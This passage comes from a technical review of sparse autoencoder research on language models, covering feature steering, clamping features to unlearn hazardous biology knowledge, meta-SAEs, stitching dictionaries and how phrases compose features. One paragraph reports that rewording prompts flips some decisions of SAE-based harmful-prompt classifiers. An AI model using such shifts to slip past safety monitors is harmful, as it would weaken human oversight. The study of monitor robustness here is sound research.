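On several sites, the selected features scored about as well at steering as LoRA did in the original benchmark. Prompting was still better overall, but the gap almost closed when the score counted only whether the concept appeared in the answer. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because simple topics are easier to work into an answer. But better labels can't fully explain the selected features' results, because those features also beat random ones when both kept their original labels.

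Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so features selected for detecting a topic often produced it too. Choosing better detectors didn't help in AxBench, but AxBench started from a fixed list of concepts, some of which may have no good feature, whereas the reply looked for the features that best matched any of a site's common tags. The reply shows that some features steer well, but AxBench is a better guide to what to expect for a concept chosen in advance.

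Neither study tests whether a feature adds the whole concept. The grader checks whether the concept appears in an answer, so a baseball feature could get full marks for a few natural references to baseball, even if it added little else that the model knows about the sport.

### The cost to general ability

In AxBench, increasing the strength of any steering method made the model worse at following instructions. In earlier layers, the concept became more noticeable as strength increased, up to a point, and then less noticeable. So there may be no setting at which a feature adds the whole concept without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

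Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured this cost for Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a description of a behaviour and sets several SAE features to produce it. They tried 14 behaviours, such as being funny or empathetic, while two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions and explained their reasoning. The models' explanations showed the requested behaviour more strongly with Auto Steer than with a simple prompt, but they gave fewer correct answers:

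| Model | Accuracy with prompting | Accuracy with Auto Steer | Coherence with prompting (out of 5) | Coherence with Auto Steer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 66% | 46% | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 70B | 87% | 73% | 4.9 | 3.9 |

How much accuracy fell depended on the behaviour. On the smaller model, steering towards an "educational" style reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as random guessing on four-option questions. Part of the drop came from answers that weren't in the required format, which the researchers counted as wrong. Prompting for the same behaviours didn't lower accuracy, so the drop comes from the steering and not from the behaviours.

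Auto Steer changes several features at once, so these figures don't show how much damage changing a single feature would do. Jørgensen and Hansen, who got better results with single features, still call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage".

### Removing a body of knowledge

The main evidence on whether removing a feature removes the whole concept comes from attempts to make models forget dangerous biology. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used multiple-choice questions from WMDP-bio, a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. For Gemma-2B, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

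They began with a feature in Gemma-2B that fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. One test question was why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, and the feature fired mainly on the correct option, which mentioned selective pressure. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the correct option a probability above 0.99, and a value of −5 changed little. At about −20, the model instead gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99. Its performance on unrelated subjects didn't fall until the value went below −30.

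Clamping a feature to a negative value does more than remove it. Suppose the feature has a value of 10 on some token, close to its highest on the biology text, and its decoder direction is d. Setting it to zero subtracts 10d from the activation, which removes the feature's contribution. Setting it to −20 subtracts a further 20d, which adds a contribution in the opposite direction. The model's confidence in a wrong answer also suggests that the clamp pushed it towards another option, since a model that had only lost the knowledge should be unsure.

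The result also depended on the order of the options. With the feature suppressed, the model got this question wrong in 19 of the 24 orders, while guessing would get it wrong in about 18. For other features and questions, the number of orders the model got wrong ranged from 2 to 24.

To remove more of the subject, Farrell and colleagues chose features in the newer Gemma-2-2B that fired often on text about dangerous biology and rarely on Wikipedia text, and clamped them to negative values whenever they fired. Clamping ten features gave a better trade-off between forgetting and damage than clamping 20 or 50, when the researchers measured damage on ordinary web text. They compared this method with RMU, which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on dangerous text. For a similar amount of forgetting, clamping harmed the model's answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but harmed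 its prediction of web text less.

The features might serve only to detect biology, after which any large disturbance might be enough to spoil the answer. To test this, the researchers kept the same detectors but wrote random features' directions into the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage, so the particular directions mattered. In Gemma-2B, the random directions worked just as well, so the loss of knowledge there is weak evidence of what the biology features contain.

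Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, reported better results on the base version of Gemma-2-2B. They chose features in a similar way, but required them to be rarer in safe biology text and raised the threshold at which clamping began. Their most effective variant used biology features only to trigger the clamping. When any of ten such features fired, it clamped a different feature, labelled as related to refusing requests, to −500.

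| Method | Dangerous biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamping five biology features to −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamping the refusal feature to −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Guessing would score 25%, so all three methods removed most of the model's measurable advantage over guessing on dangerous biology. But the method with the best result did not change the values of the biology features themselves. When the researchers attacked the resulting model with text designed to extract a correct answer, it kept producing gibberish. So a score near chance can mean that the model no longer functions properly on a subject, even though it still contains the knowledge.

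Farrell and colleagues point out that that knowledge remains in the weights, because clamping changes only the activations. Anyone who can run the model without the clamp can recover it. This limits what clamping can do for safety, but it would be true even if each feature captured its whole concept, so it isn't evidence that the features are incomplete.

Comparing such methods also requires a limit on the damage they do, since a sufficiently damaged model will fail any test. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) therefore counts only settings that keep accuracy above 0.99 on unrelated questions the model could already answer, and reports the lowest score on dangerous biology among those settings.

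### Incomplete, badly chosen or badly set?

When clamping a feature fails to add or remove a concept, the feature may be incomplete, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong feature or strength. In the bat question, clamping the feature to zero didn't change the answer, but clamping it to −20 reversed it. A stronger clamp can't show whether the feature is complete, though, because an intervention that works only by writing the opposite of the concept may override copies of the concept that simple removal would leave intact.

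The choice of features explains at least some of the failures. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the side effects in the work of Farrell and colleagues to how they selected features and to clamping them at one fixed negative value. Their selection method assumes that features which fire often on dangerous text also hold the dangerous knowledge. The split between input and output features is a reason to doubt this, because a feature can fire reliably on a subject but have little influence on the model's answers.

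To show that a feature is incomplete, researchers would need to find the best available feature for a concept, remove it cleanly and still see the model use the concept. The biology experiments are poorly suited to this because dangerous biology is a whole field, and even an SAE with one perfect feature per concept would need many features to cover it. The two features for green are a better case. Inhibiting the one for hex codes left the model able to name the colour of grass, so that feature controls only part of what the model does with green. Goel and colleagues don't report whether the model can still produce the hex code when the colour-naming feature is inhibited, so it's unclear whether that feature also controls only one use.

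Even when removing a feature fully removes a concept from an activation, the model can still recover the concept from elsewhere. The bat question spelled out its answer options, so later layers could have recovered "selective pressure" from other parts of the text. In the first-letter experiments, by contrast, zeroing the "short" feature made the model much worse at giving the word's first letter. Training a new probe on the activation after zeroing a feature could help explain why a concept survives. If the probe still detected the concept, the feature had not held all of it. If the probe failed but the model still used the concept, the model must have recovered it from another token or in a later layer.

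## Is a specific feature built out of broader ones?

When a single feature doesn't control a whole concept, one can try building the concept from several broader features. In the simplest case, the specific feature's decoder direction would be close to a weighted sum of the broader features' decoder directions. Many features are partly such sums, but the broader features usually leave much of the direction unexplained, and for some features they account for very little of it.

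A good match is stronger evidence when it uses fewer parts. An activation in the smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so a weighted sum of 768 independent directions can produce any direction, whatever those 768 stand for. A good match from only three or four is much less likely to occur by chance.

### Why training favours combinations

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use coloured shapes to show why SAEs learn combined features. Suppose a model has one direction for each of three colours and three shapes, and every colour occurs with every shape. An SAE could learn the six parts or the nine combinations, such as "blue square". If the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and each part is present at strength 1, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

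| What the SAE learns | Features needed | Features active per coloured shape | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 6 | 2 | 2λ |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape exactly, so the one with combinations is preferred because its penalty is lower. Absorption happens for the same reason, but it requires one concept to imply another, as "short" implies its first letter. Here colour doesn't predict shape, yet combining them still lowers the penalty.

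Combinations take up more of the dictionary than their parts do, and their number grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 features if each colour and shape has its own, but 100 if each combination does. A small SAE may only have room for the parts, while a large one can fit many combinations. Making an SAE larger can therefore replace the broad features that someone would want to combine.

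The argument goes back to a blog post by Till (2024), *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, which also describes a second drawback. Suppose an SAE has room for three features, and the model represents two common concepts and a rare one. The SAE may use one feature for each common concept alone and the third for the two together, leaving none for the rare concept.

In the simplified setting above, the combined feature lowers the loss by (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ, each time the common concepts occur together. Leaving out the rare concept raises the loss by 1 − λ each time it occurs alone, because the squared error rises by 1 while the penalty falls by λ. If λ is 0.1, dropping the rare concept lowers the total loss once the common pair occurs about 15 times as often as the rare concept does alone.

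Till used this to explain why an early Anthropic SAE had hundreds of features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose or physics writing. The model might have one direction for "the" and one for each context, while the SAE learns the combinations. A larger SAE could then split "the in mathematics" into "the in topology" and "the in abstract algebra" even if the model had no such units. A commenter on the post argued that an SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature. It would be perfectly sparse and accurate, but we would learn nothing from it about how the activations are organised.

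In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in a case where they knew the right answer. They trained a tiny network to store four concepts in two dimensions. The concepts were of two kinds, like two colours and two shapes, and every example contained one of each kind, chosen independently. The network stored the two concepts of each kind as opposite directions along one axis. The SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, each of which stands for a pair of concepts, like one colour with one shape.

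In one version, the two concepts in an example always had the same strength. The data then consisted of four pairs, and Anders and colleagues concede that the pairs may describe it more naturally than the parts do. But the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly when the strengths varied independently. The penalty can explain this too. If each strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1.00λ with part features and 0.94λ with diagonal ones, even though most examples then need two diagonal features.

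Combined features persisted in some SAEs even when 75% of the examples contained a single concept. By the same calculation, part features should have the lower penalty in that case, at 0.63λ against 0.77λ. So some of these SAEs may have reached a worse solution during training, and the penalty may not be the only cause of combined features.

This toy model is unusually favourable to combinations. Two colours and two shapes make four parts and four pairs, so learning the pairs needs no more features than learning the parts. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the parts as the sets of colours and shapes grow and each pair becomes rare. They also tried Till's proposal to penalise features with similar directions. It didn't help, because the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four original directions. The penalty would apply more strongly in a larger dictionary, where "blue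 square" and "blue circle" share a component.

### Taking features apart with a meta-SAE

To find out whether real features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. They call this a meta-SAE. Each decoder direction serves as one training example, and the meta-SAE has to rebuild it from a few directions of its own:

dᵢ ≈ b + y₁m₁ + y₂m₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, each m is the direction of a meta-feature, each y is how strongly that meta-feature is present in feature i, and b is a constant. The original SAE had 49,152 features and took its input from layer 8 of GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-features, about four of which were active for each original feature, so each meta-feature helped rebuild about 85 features on average.

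Three of the results give an idea of what the parts look like:

| Feature | Parts found by the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists and their work; well-known people; outer space; German; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | playing sport; leagues; Ireland; actions in general; an initial R |
| Android (the phone software) | operating systems; mobile phones; cities in California |

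Most of these parts are broader concepts that a person might use to describe the feature. Others reflect spelling or looser associations, such as the Californian cities in the Android feature. Except for the capital E, the parts of the Einstein feature would also fit other well-known German physicists. Most of what distinguishes Einstein from them must therefore be in the part of the direction that the meta-SAE fails to reconstruct.

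That part can be large. Across all the features, the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. For a typical direction of length 1, the parts add up to a vector of length roughly 0.74, leaving a remainder of length roughly 0.67 at right angles to it. This is still far better than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a direction in a space of this size. So the features share a lot of structure, but a decomposition like "Einstein equals scientist plus German plus famous person" typically leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained.

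Leask and colleagues also checked whether the parts made sense. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature's own description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by guessing. The four wrong options described random features, so a rough idea of the subject would often have been enough. The test shows that the parts are related to the feature, but they could still miss most of what makes it specific.

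The meta-features are useful here mainly because many of the 2,304 closely match features of a smaller SAE, which has 3,072 features and was trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's direction with its nearest match from an SAE of similar size and retrained only the encoder. This made the reconstruction of the large SAE's features only slightly worse, so an ordinary small SAE can supply the parts about as well as the meta-SAE can.

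This is the best direct evidence that specific features contain broader ones, but the specific and broad features come from different SAEs. The large SAE may have no general "scientist" feature, either because it has split that feature into narrower ones or because more specific features have absorbed some of its cases. Building an Einstein feature from broader ones might therefore require a smaller SAE, or a design such as the Matryoshka SAE that keeps general features alongside specific ones.

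A meta-SAE doesn't necessarily find the smallest parts either. It also has a sparsity objective, so it too can learn a common combination of parts as a single meta-feature. Its size affects how finely it splits features. If it had as many meta-features as there are features, it could assign each feature its own meta-feature, and every feature would then look indivisible.

### Moving features between dictionaries

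The meta-SAE shows how much of a specific feature can be built from broader parts. Leask and colleagues use another method, which they call stitching, to find what a smaller SAE lacks. They add a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature has added missing information. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented much the same content, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

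They applied this to eight GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 33,000. Testing every possible group of features would take too long, so they instead sorted the larger SAE's features by their highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE, comparing decoder directions. In GPT-2, they labelled features above 0.7 "reconstruction" features and the rest "novel".

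An early account of the work by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the results of adding each of 1,536 features to the SAE with 768:

| Highest similarity to a feature in the smaller SAE | Adding the feature lowers the error | Adding the feature raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

Nearly 96% of the novel features improved the smaller SAE, compared with 32% of the others. Adding all 657 novel features reduced the error by almost 10%.

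According to the summary of that account, about 65% of a larger SAE's features carry similar information to the smaller one's and 35% are new. In the pair above, which also appears in the later paper, the split is 57% to 43%. Neither split should be taken as a constant. Bussmann and Leask describe the threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary, and the later work on Gemma used 0.4 because adding features stopped helping at about that point. Between two GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a match above 0.7, so retraining alone would leave only about 6% unmatched. Most of the 43% therefore comes from the difference in size.

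The researchers swapped features above the threshold instead of adding them. They linked each feature of the larger SAE to every similar feature of the smaller one, then swapped whole linked groups. The swaps almost always reduced the number of features active per token, as one would expect from the coloured shapes. Some groups showed ordinary splitting. In others, one feature of the larger SAE was similar to several features of the smaller one, as a "blue square" feature would be to "blue" and "square" features.

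Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary without such features. They began with the smallest SAE, added only the novel features from larger and larger ones, and retrained the decoder. The resulting dictionary had 10,485 features, with about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288 features. Its reconstructions were more accurate, as expected with more than twice as many features active. The comparison suggests that each omitted feature combines content that other features could write together, so fewer features need to be active.

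### Which features can broader ones rebuild?

The threshold compares a feature with one other feature at a time, so the labels "reconstruction" and "novel" don't establish whether a feature can be built from broader ones.

If a specific direction has a similarity above 0.7 to each of two perpendicular broader directions, those two account for at least 0.7² + 0.7² = 98% of its squared length, so it is almost exactly their sum. But an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 0.58 to each. This is below the GPT-2 threshold of 0.7, so the mixture would count as novel even though the smaller SAE contains all three directions. At the Gemma threshold of 0.4, an equal mixture of up to six perpendicular directions would count as reconstruction.

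The effect on the error is a better guide, but it depends on how the smaller SAE activates its features on ordinary text. If the smaller SAE has the right directions but fails to activate them on the relevant tokens, adding the specific feature lowers the error even though no direction was missing. Testing whether a person could build the feature by hand requires fitting its direction with a few of the smaller SAE's directions and measuring what is left.

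The available numbers allow a rough estimate for one feature. The SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 did not. Its nearest features responded to "suggest", "note" and "report" (similarity 0.35), to "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and to "protect" and "security" (0.30). If these three directions are at right angles, their best combination accounts for only 30% of the squared length of the "make sure" direction. The smaller SAE also did badly on the phrase. Its error was 0.59 higher on text where the "make sure" feature fired than on other text, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE.

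Days of the week show a different relation. In reply to a comment, the researchers reported that the smallest GPT-2 SAE had one weekday feature, which became separate features for the individual days in the SAE with 49,152. The weekday direction seemed close to the average of the day directions. Each day's direction is then roughly

d(day) ≈ d(weekday) + r(day)

where r(day) is what distinguishes that day from the others. The broad feature supplies the shared part and tells us nothing about r. Whether "Monday" can be built from broader features depends on whether other broad features happen to supply its remainder.

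Taking "blue" away from "blue square" leaves "square", another general concept that a smaller SAE is likely to have. For a particular person or phrase, part of what remains after removing the broader features may be unique to it. Combining broader features should therefore work best for concepts that are intersections of general ones, and worst for names and fixed expressions. This prediction fits the examples above, but nobody has tested it across a large sample of features.

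Leask and colleagues use these results to assess whether SAEs find canonical units, their term for a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of them divides into smaller ones. The novel features show that smaller SAEs are incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that the features of larger ones are often not atomic. They recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. In their probing tests, the effect of dictionary size on the accuracy of the best single feature depended on the dataset. They studied only two language models, and all their SAEs were much smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has 34 million features.

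### Does the arithmetic match what the model does?

Even a perfect decomposition of a direction can be misleading. On the idealised circle of weekdays, where neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, the directions satisfy

d(Wednesday) = 0.80 · (d(Tuesday) + d(Thursday))

Combining Tuesday and Thursday to get Wednesday is a sparse and exact decomposition, but Wednesday lies between those days rather than consisting of them. Gupta and colleagues' evidence that Llama treats the days as separate states makes it even less likely that the model assembles one from its neighbours. A meta-SAE that happened to have meta-features for Tuesday and Thursday could still use this decomposition.

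The parts may not be unique either. Take the nine coloured shapes, add any vector v to all three colour directions, and subtract it from all three shape directions. Every sum stays the same:

(colour + v) + (shape − v) = colour + shape

We therefore can't work out from the combined features alone which directions the model uses for "blue" and "square". Examples that show a colour without a shape would help, because v would no longer cancel.

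The decomposition of the Einstein feature may correctly describe what is in the activation, but it doesn't show whether the parts produce the concept or follow from it. The model might recognise the name and then write related facts into the activation, such as that he was German and a scientist. Or it might first detect signs of a famous German scientist and arrive at Einstein from those. In either case, "German" and "scientist" would be present whenever the Einstein feature fires, and the autoencoder's training would favour a feature that writes them all at once.

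These objections weaken the claim that meta-features are the model's own building blocks. They have less force against the narrower, geometric claim that broader directions can approximate a specific one. It is still uncertain whether the model would respond to the approximation as it does to the original. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a reason for caution. Hewitt trained two steering vectors that each made a language model perform a task, but whose sum made it perform an unrelated one. A single vector could also steer the model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. Because these vectors were produced by training, they show what a model's later layers can do with a sum, but not how often adding two SAE features has unexpected effects.

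### Are neurons better units?

It is also possible that a network's basic units are not SAE features at all. Cammarata argued in an October 2026 essay that most neurons have one main job, and objects to training a second model to approximate a network and then studying the approximation. If neurons are the basic units, the division of "Einstein" into "scientist" and "German" may reveal more about SAE training than about the language model.

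Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, known as experts. Most of the neurons they studied had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish random text from passages where the neuron fired with 95% accuracy.

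Neurons also seem to combine. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A specific fact may depend on many neurons for broader concepts, much as the Einstein direction contains several broader directions. Because their experiments changed the model's answers, they give more direct evidence about its computation than an analysis of decoder directions can.

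The main disadvantage of describing a model in terms of neurons is the number needed. inneratom-ai found that models in the Gemma 3 family need between about 14,000 and 286,000 neurons per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The GPT-2 SAEs above used around 40 features per token. The two aren't directly comparable, because the neuron counts cover every layer and the SAE count covers only one, but the neuron description is clearly much longer. The same study found that, in the model Tigges and colleagues tested, including an expert that is always on raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

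Switching to neurons also wouldn't necessarily settle how specific a unit should be. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broad concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger networks instead had several neurons for particular cars. SAE features split in a similar way as dictionaries grow, so the splitting may come partly from how networks use extra capacity, and not only from the sparsity penalty.

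## Does a phrase switch on the features of its parts?

Even when a specific feature's direction is close to a sum of broader ones, the broader features may not activate when the specific concept appears. Phrases are useful for testing this because their parts, such as "yellow" and "shovel" in "yellow shovel", also occur on their own. In real models, adding a single adjective can turn off about half of the features that activate on the noun, so a phrase does not always activate all the features of its parts. Some of that loss may have little to do with the noun's meaning.

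### The union expectation

Write S(x) for the set of features that fire on x. The expectation is

S(yellow shovel) ≈ S(yellow) ∪ S(shovel)

where ∪ joins two sets into one. It follows if the model adds the directions of the two concepts and the SAE has a separate feature for each.

Not every phrase can switch on all the features of its parts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a toy lion, where "toy" should perhaps remove features such as "ferocious" and "large" from "lion" and add ones such as "cuddly". It is reasonable to expect a phrase to switch on the features of all its parts only when the modifier doesn't change the noun's other properties, as colours usually don't.

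TopK SAEs can't keep all the features of a phrase's parts, because they activate a fixed number of features per token. If that number is 32 and "yellow" adds eight new features to the token "shovel", the SAE must drop eight of the token's original 32 features, or 25%, even if nothing else changes.

### A toy model that meets the expectation

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, first checked whether SAEs can behave this way when the right answer is known. They built artificial activations from 10 to 100 concepts with nearly perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each concept was present 20% of the time, independently of the others. They trained ReLU SAEs on these activations, then presented two concepts separately and together. They compared the features that fired on the pair with the features that fired on either concept alone.

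They measured recall (the share of expected features that fired), precision (the share of firing features that were expected) and the overlap between expected and firing features. All three were typically between 0.8 and 1. The clearest failures came from narrow SAEs trained on ten concepts, where some expected features didn't fire but unexpected ones rarely did.

The result held with up to 5,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions, once the SAE was wide enough. In the largest case, some SAEs succeeded with fewer features than concepts. Wide SAEs also did well when Bolik and colleagues took the concept directions from a real SAE's decoder.

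The toy model's conditions make it more likely that a phrase will activate the features of its parts. The model contains only independent concepts, so it leaves out absorption, a main reason general features fail to activate.

### Adding adjectives to real nouns

For the test on language models, Bolik and colleagues put 200 nouns into sentences of the form "This is a shovel." They then placed up to five adjectives before each noun, one at a time, mostly for properties such as colour, size and condition. The models read from left to right, so the activation at "shovel" can include information about the adjectives before it. At each step, the researchers recorded the features that fired on the noun's own tokens and calculated

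lost share = (features that fire on the bare noun but not on the noun in the phrase) / (features that fire on the bare noun)

The lost share was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth, and in the deeper layers it reached around 50% with a single adjective. These trends were broadly similar across Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

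The first adjective usually caused the largest drop. Bolik and colleagues suggest that it changes the representation from a bare noun to a described one, and that further adjectives then need less adjustment. If so, some of the lost features may never have been about shovels. For example, a feature that fires on "shovel" because the word comes straight after "a" should switch off when another word comes between them. Descriptions written by a language model were slightly worse at predicting when the lost features fired than when the surviving ones did.

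The lost share also weights every feature equally, so a feature that drops from just above its threshold to just below it counts as much as one that drops from its maximum to zero.

In a separate experiment, Bolik and colleagues tested whether the overlap between sets of active features matches human judgements of similarity. Text snippets with overlapping sets often shared a subject, such as political conferences. But the overlap between the sets for "bird" and for particular birds was nearly unrelated to how typical those birds seem to people, and the same was true of most other categories. The overlap matched the similarity between the model's activations more closely than it matched human judgements.

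### What happens to the lost features

A feature that doesn't fire in one layer may have fired in an earlier one. Bolik and colleagues checked for this by applying the SAE from the layer where each feature went missing to the activations of all earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the features lost in middle layers had fired earlier in the phrase, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for features lost in early or late layers. Some of the noun's features therefore seem to be available for part of the computation and then disappear, though an SAE may be less reliable on layers it wasn't trained on.

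The researchers also examined the encoder's response before the threshold is applied. A strongly negative response would suggest that the adjective pushes the activation away from the feature's direction, while a response near zero means the activation barely lines up with it. Among the lost features that had fired earlier, around 80% had a response near zero at the noun, and few had a negative one. In this model, the adjective mostly seems to weaken the noun's features rather than push the activation in the opposite direction.

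Mistral 7B was an exception, with almost all such features negative. The difference may come partly from how "near zero" is measured. The Gemma SAEs have learned thresholds, and "near zero" includes positive responses below them. Mistral's SAE uses ReLU, which fires on any positive response, so a silent feature counts as near zero only if its response is between −0.1 and 0. GPT-2 showed no clear pattern.

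### Interference and absorption

One possible explanation is interference. Feature directions are not exactly perpendicular, so adding "yellow" could lower the response of a "shovel" feature by accident. To estimate this effect, Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of up to 2,000 decoder directions to the noun's activation, scaling each combination to the same length as the activation.

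In some layers of the Gemma models, combinations with only positive weights caused losses similar to those from real adjectives. But these losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, whereas losses from real adjectives tended to grow with depth. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, random combinations caused large losses whether the weights were positive, negative or mixed, even though real adjectives had similar effects in all the models. The researchers conclude that interference probably contributes to the losses from real adjectives but can't fully explain them.

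Absorption could also explain the lost features, since a narrow feature for "yellow shovel" could fire in place of the general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because their Gemma SAEs were trained with the Matryoshka method, which reduces absorption, and showed the same trends as the other SAEs. This evidence is at most suggestive, because Matryoshka SAEs still absorb to some extent and the comparison was between SAEs on different language models. A more direct test would be to check whether the features that newly fire on the phrase contain the directions of the lost ones.

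### The same request in a different setting

The adjective experiment needs a baseline, because a word's features may also change when the surrounding text changes but the word's meaning doesn't. Mei and Ma (2026) provide a rough one in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*. They made different versions of 1,000 short prompts, keeping a phrase the same, and compared the features on that phrase's last token, using 27 SAEs from eight language models.

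| Change to the prompt | Share of original features that went silent |
|---|---|
| An unrelated sentence in front | 47% |
| A distracting instruction in front | 49% |
| An instruction such as "Restate and answer this same request" | 45% |
| A label such as "Prompt:" | 48% |
| Extra punctuation | 19% |
| Another word of the same type, such as "Olivia" for "Maya" | 13% |

An irrelevant sentence about an office window can therefore turn off about as many features as an adjective does in the deeper layers. Some of the loss that Bolik and colleagues measured may come from any change in the preceding text rather than from combining concepts. The two studies used different models and phrases, so their figures are not directly comparable. Repeating the adjective experiment with added words unrelated to the noun would separate the two effects.

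The changes were systematic. For each prompt and type of change, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features that moved a lot and in a consistent direction. On new versions of the prompt, these features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from the 400 that had moved most. In Pythia-70M, preventing the model from attending to the added text reduced the changes to 5–10% of their original size. So the features on a word partly reflect what the model has copied from the words before it.

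Such shifts can affect a monitor's decisions. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the prompts in these ways altered 4.2–9.5% of the classifiers' decisions. Restoring about 20 features to their original values corrected about 72% of the resulting errors. The restoration changed only the classifiers' input, so it shows how the classifiers use the features but not how the language model does.

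### Features that fire in clusters

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B for features that fire together. Two independent features that each fire on 1% of tokens would both fire on 0.01% of tokens. Many pairs fired together much less often than they would if they were independent, and some much more often. The researchers linked the features that fired together most and studied the resulting clusters.

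One cluster of features in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A central feature is active in every case, while others respond to particular phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" and "all of" features both fire on "many of" and "almost all of", but "some of" is stronger on the first phrase and "all of" is stronger on the second. This is a good example of meaning built from parts, but the difference between the two phrases depends on how strongly the features fire. The union expectation is only about whether features fire, so it would treat the phrases as the same.

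A feature's role in a cluster can also be hard to see from its top examples. In layer 0 of GPT-2, Clarke and colleagues found one feature for each day of the week and an eighth that looks like a second feature for Tuesday. When the eighth fires with another day's feature, it indicates that the token has no space before it.

Two features may also fire together because the text is ambiguous. GPT-2 has one feature for "how" in questions and another for "how" expressing degree, as in "how difficult this is". Both are partly active on "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. The features seem to represent alternatives here, so reading them as a combination would be a mistake.

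Clusters became smaller and less common as SAEs grew. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, as in the example of the coloured shapes, a larger SAE has room for features such as "red circle". The toy model of Bolik and colleagues did better with more features, but its concepts appeared together only by chance, whereas ordinary text repeats many phrases. Clarke and colleagues chose their examples by looking for clusters they could interpret, so it is unclear how typical those examples are. Clusters in Gemma-2-2B were generally harder to interpret.

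### Which colour belongs to which shape?

Even a phrase that activated all the features of its parts could leave something out. Suppose one activation has to describe a red square and a blue triangle. Adding the four directions gives

red + square + blue + triangle

Adding up the features of a blue square and a red triangle gives the same sum as adding up those of a red square and a blue triangle, so both pairs give the same list of features. Something else has to record which colour goes with which shape, which is known as the binding problem. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck. They survey several ways a network might solve the problem, and describe their arguments about the consequences for SAEs as conjectural.

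A network could have a separate direction for each combination of concepts, such as "red square". Mathematically, it could form one by multiplying every number in one concept's vector by every number in the other's, then compressing the result. But m concepts give up to m² ordered pairs, many of them rare. "Inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to get a feature while "inspiring architecture" is not, so an SAE would miss a combination that the network represents. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence for this kind of multiplication, with largely negative results for the image model CLIP and some positive signs in older recurrent networks.

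A network could also give each object its own slot. If x describes the first object and y the second, it can store

r = x + Ay

where A is a fixed matrix that turns the second object's directions into new ones. The two scenes now differ:

(red + square) + A(blue + triangle)

(blue + square) + A(red + triangle)

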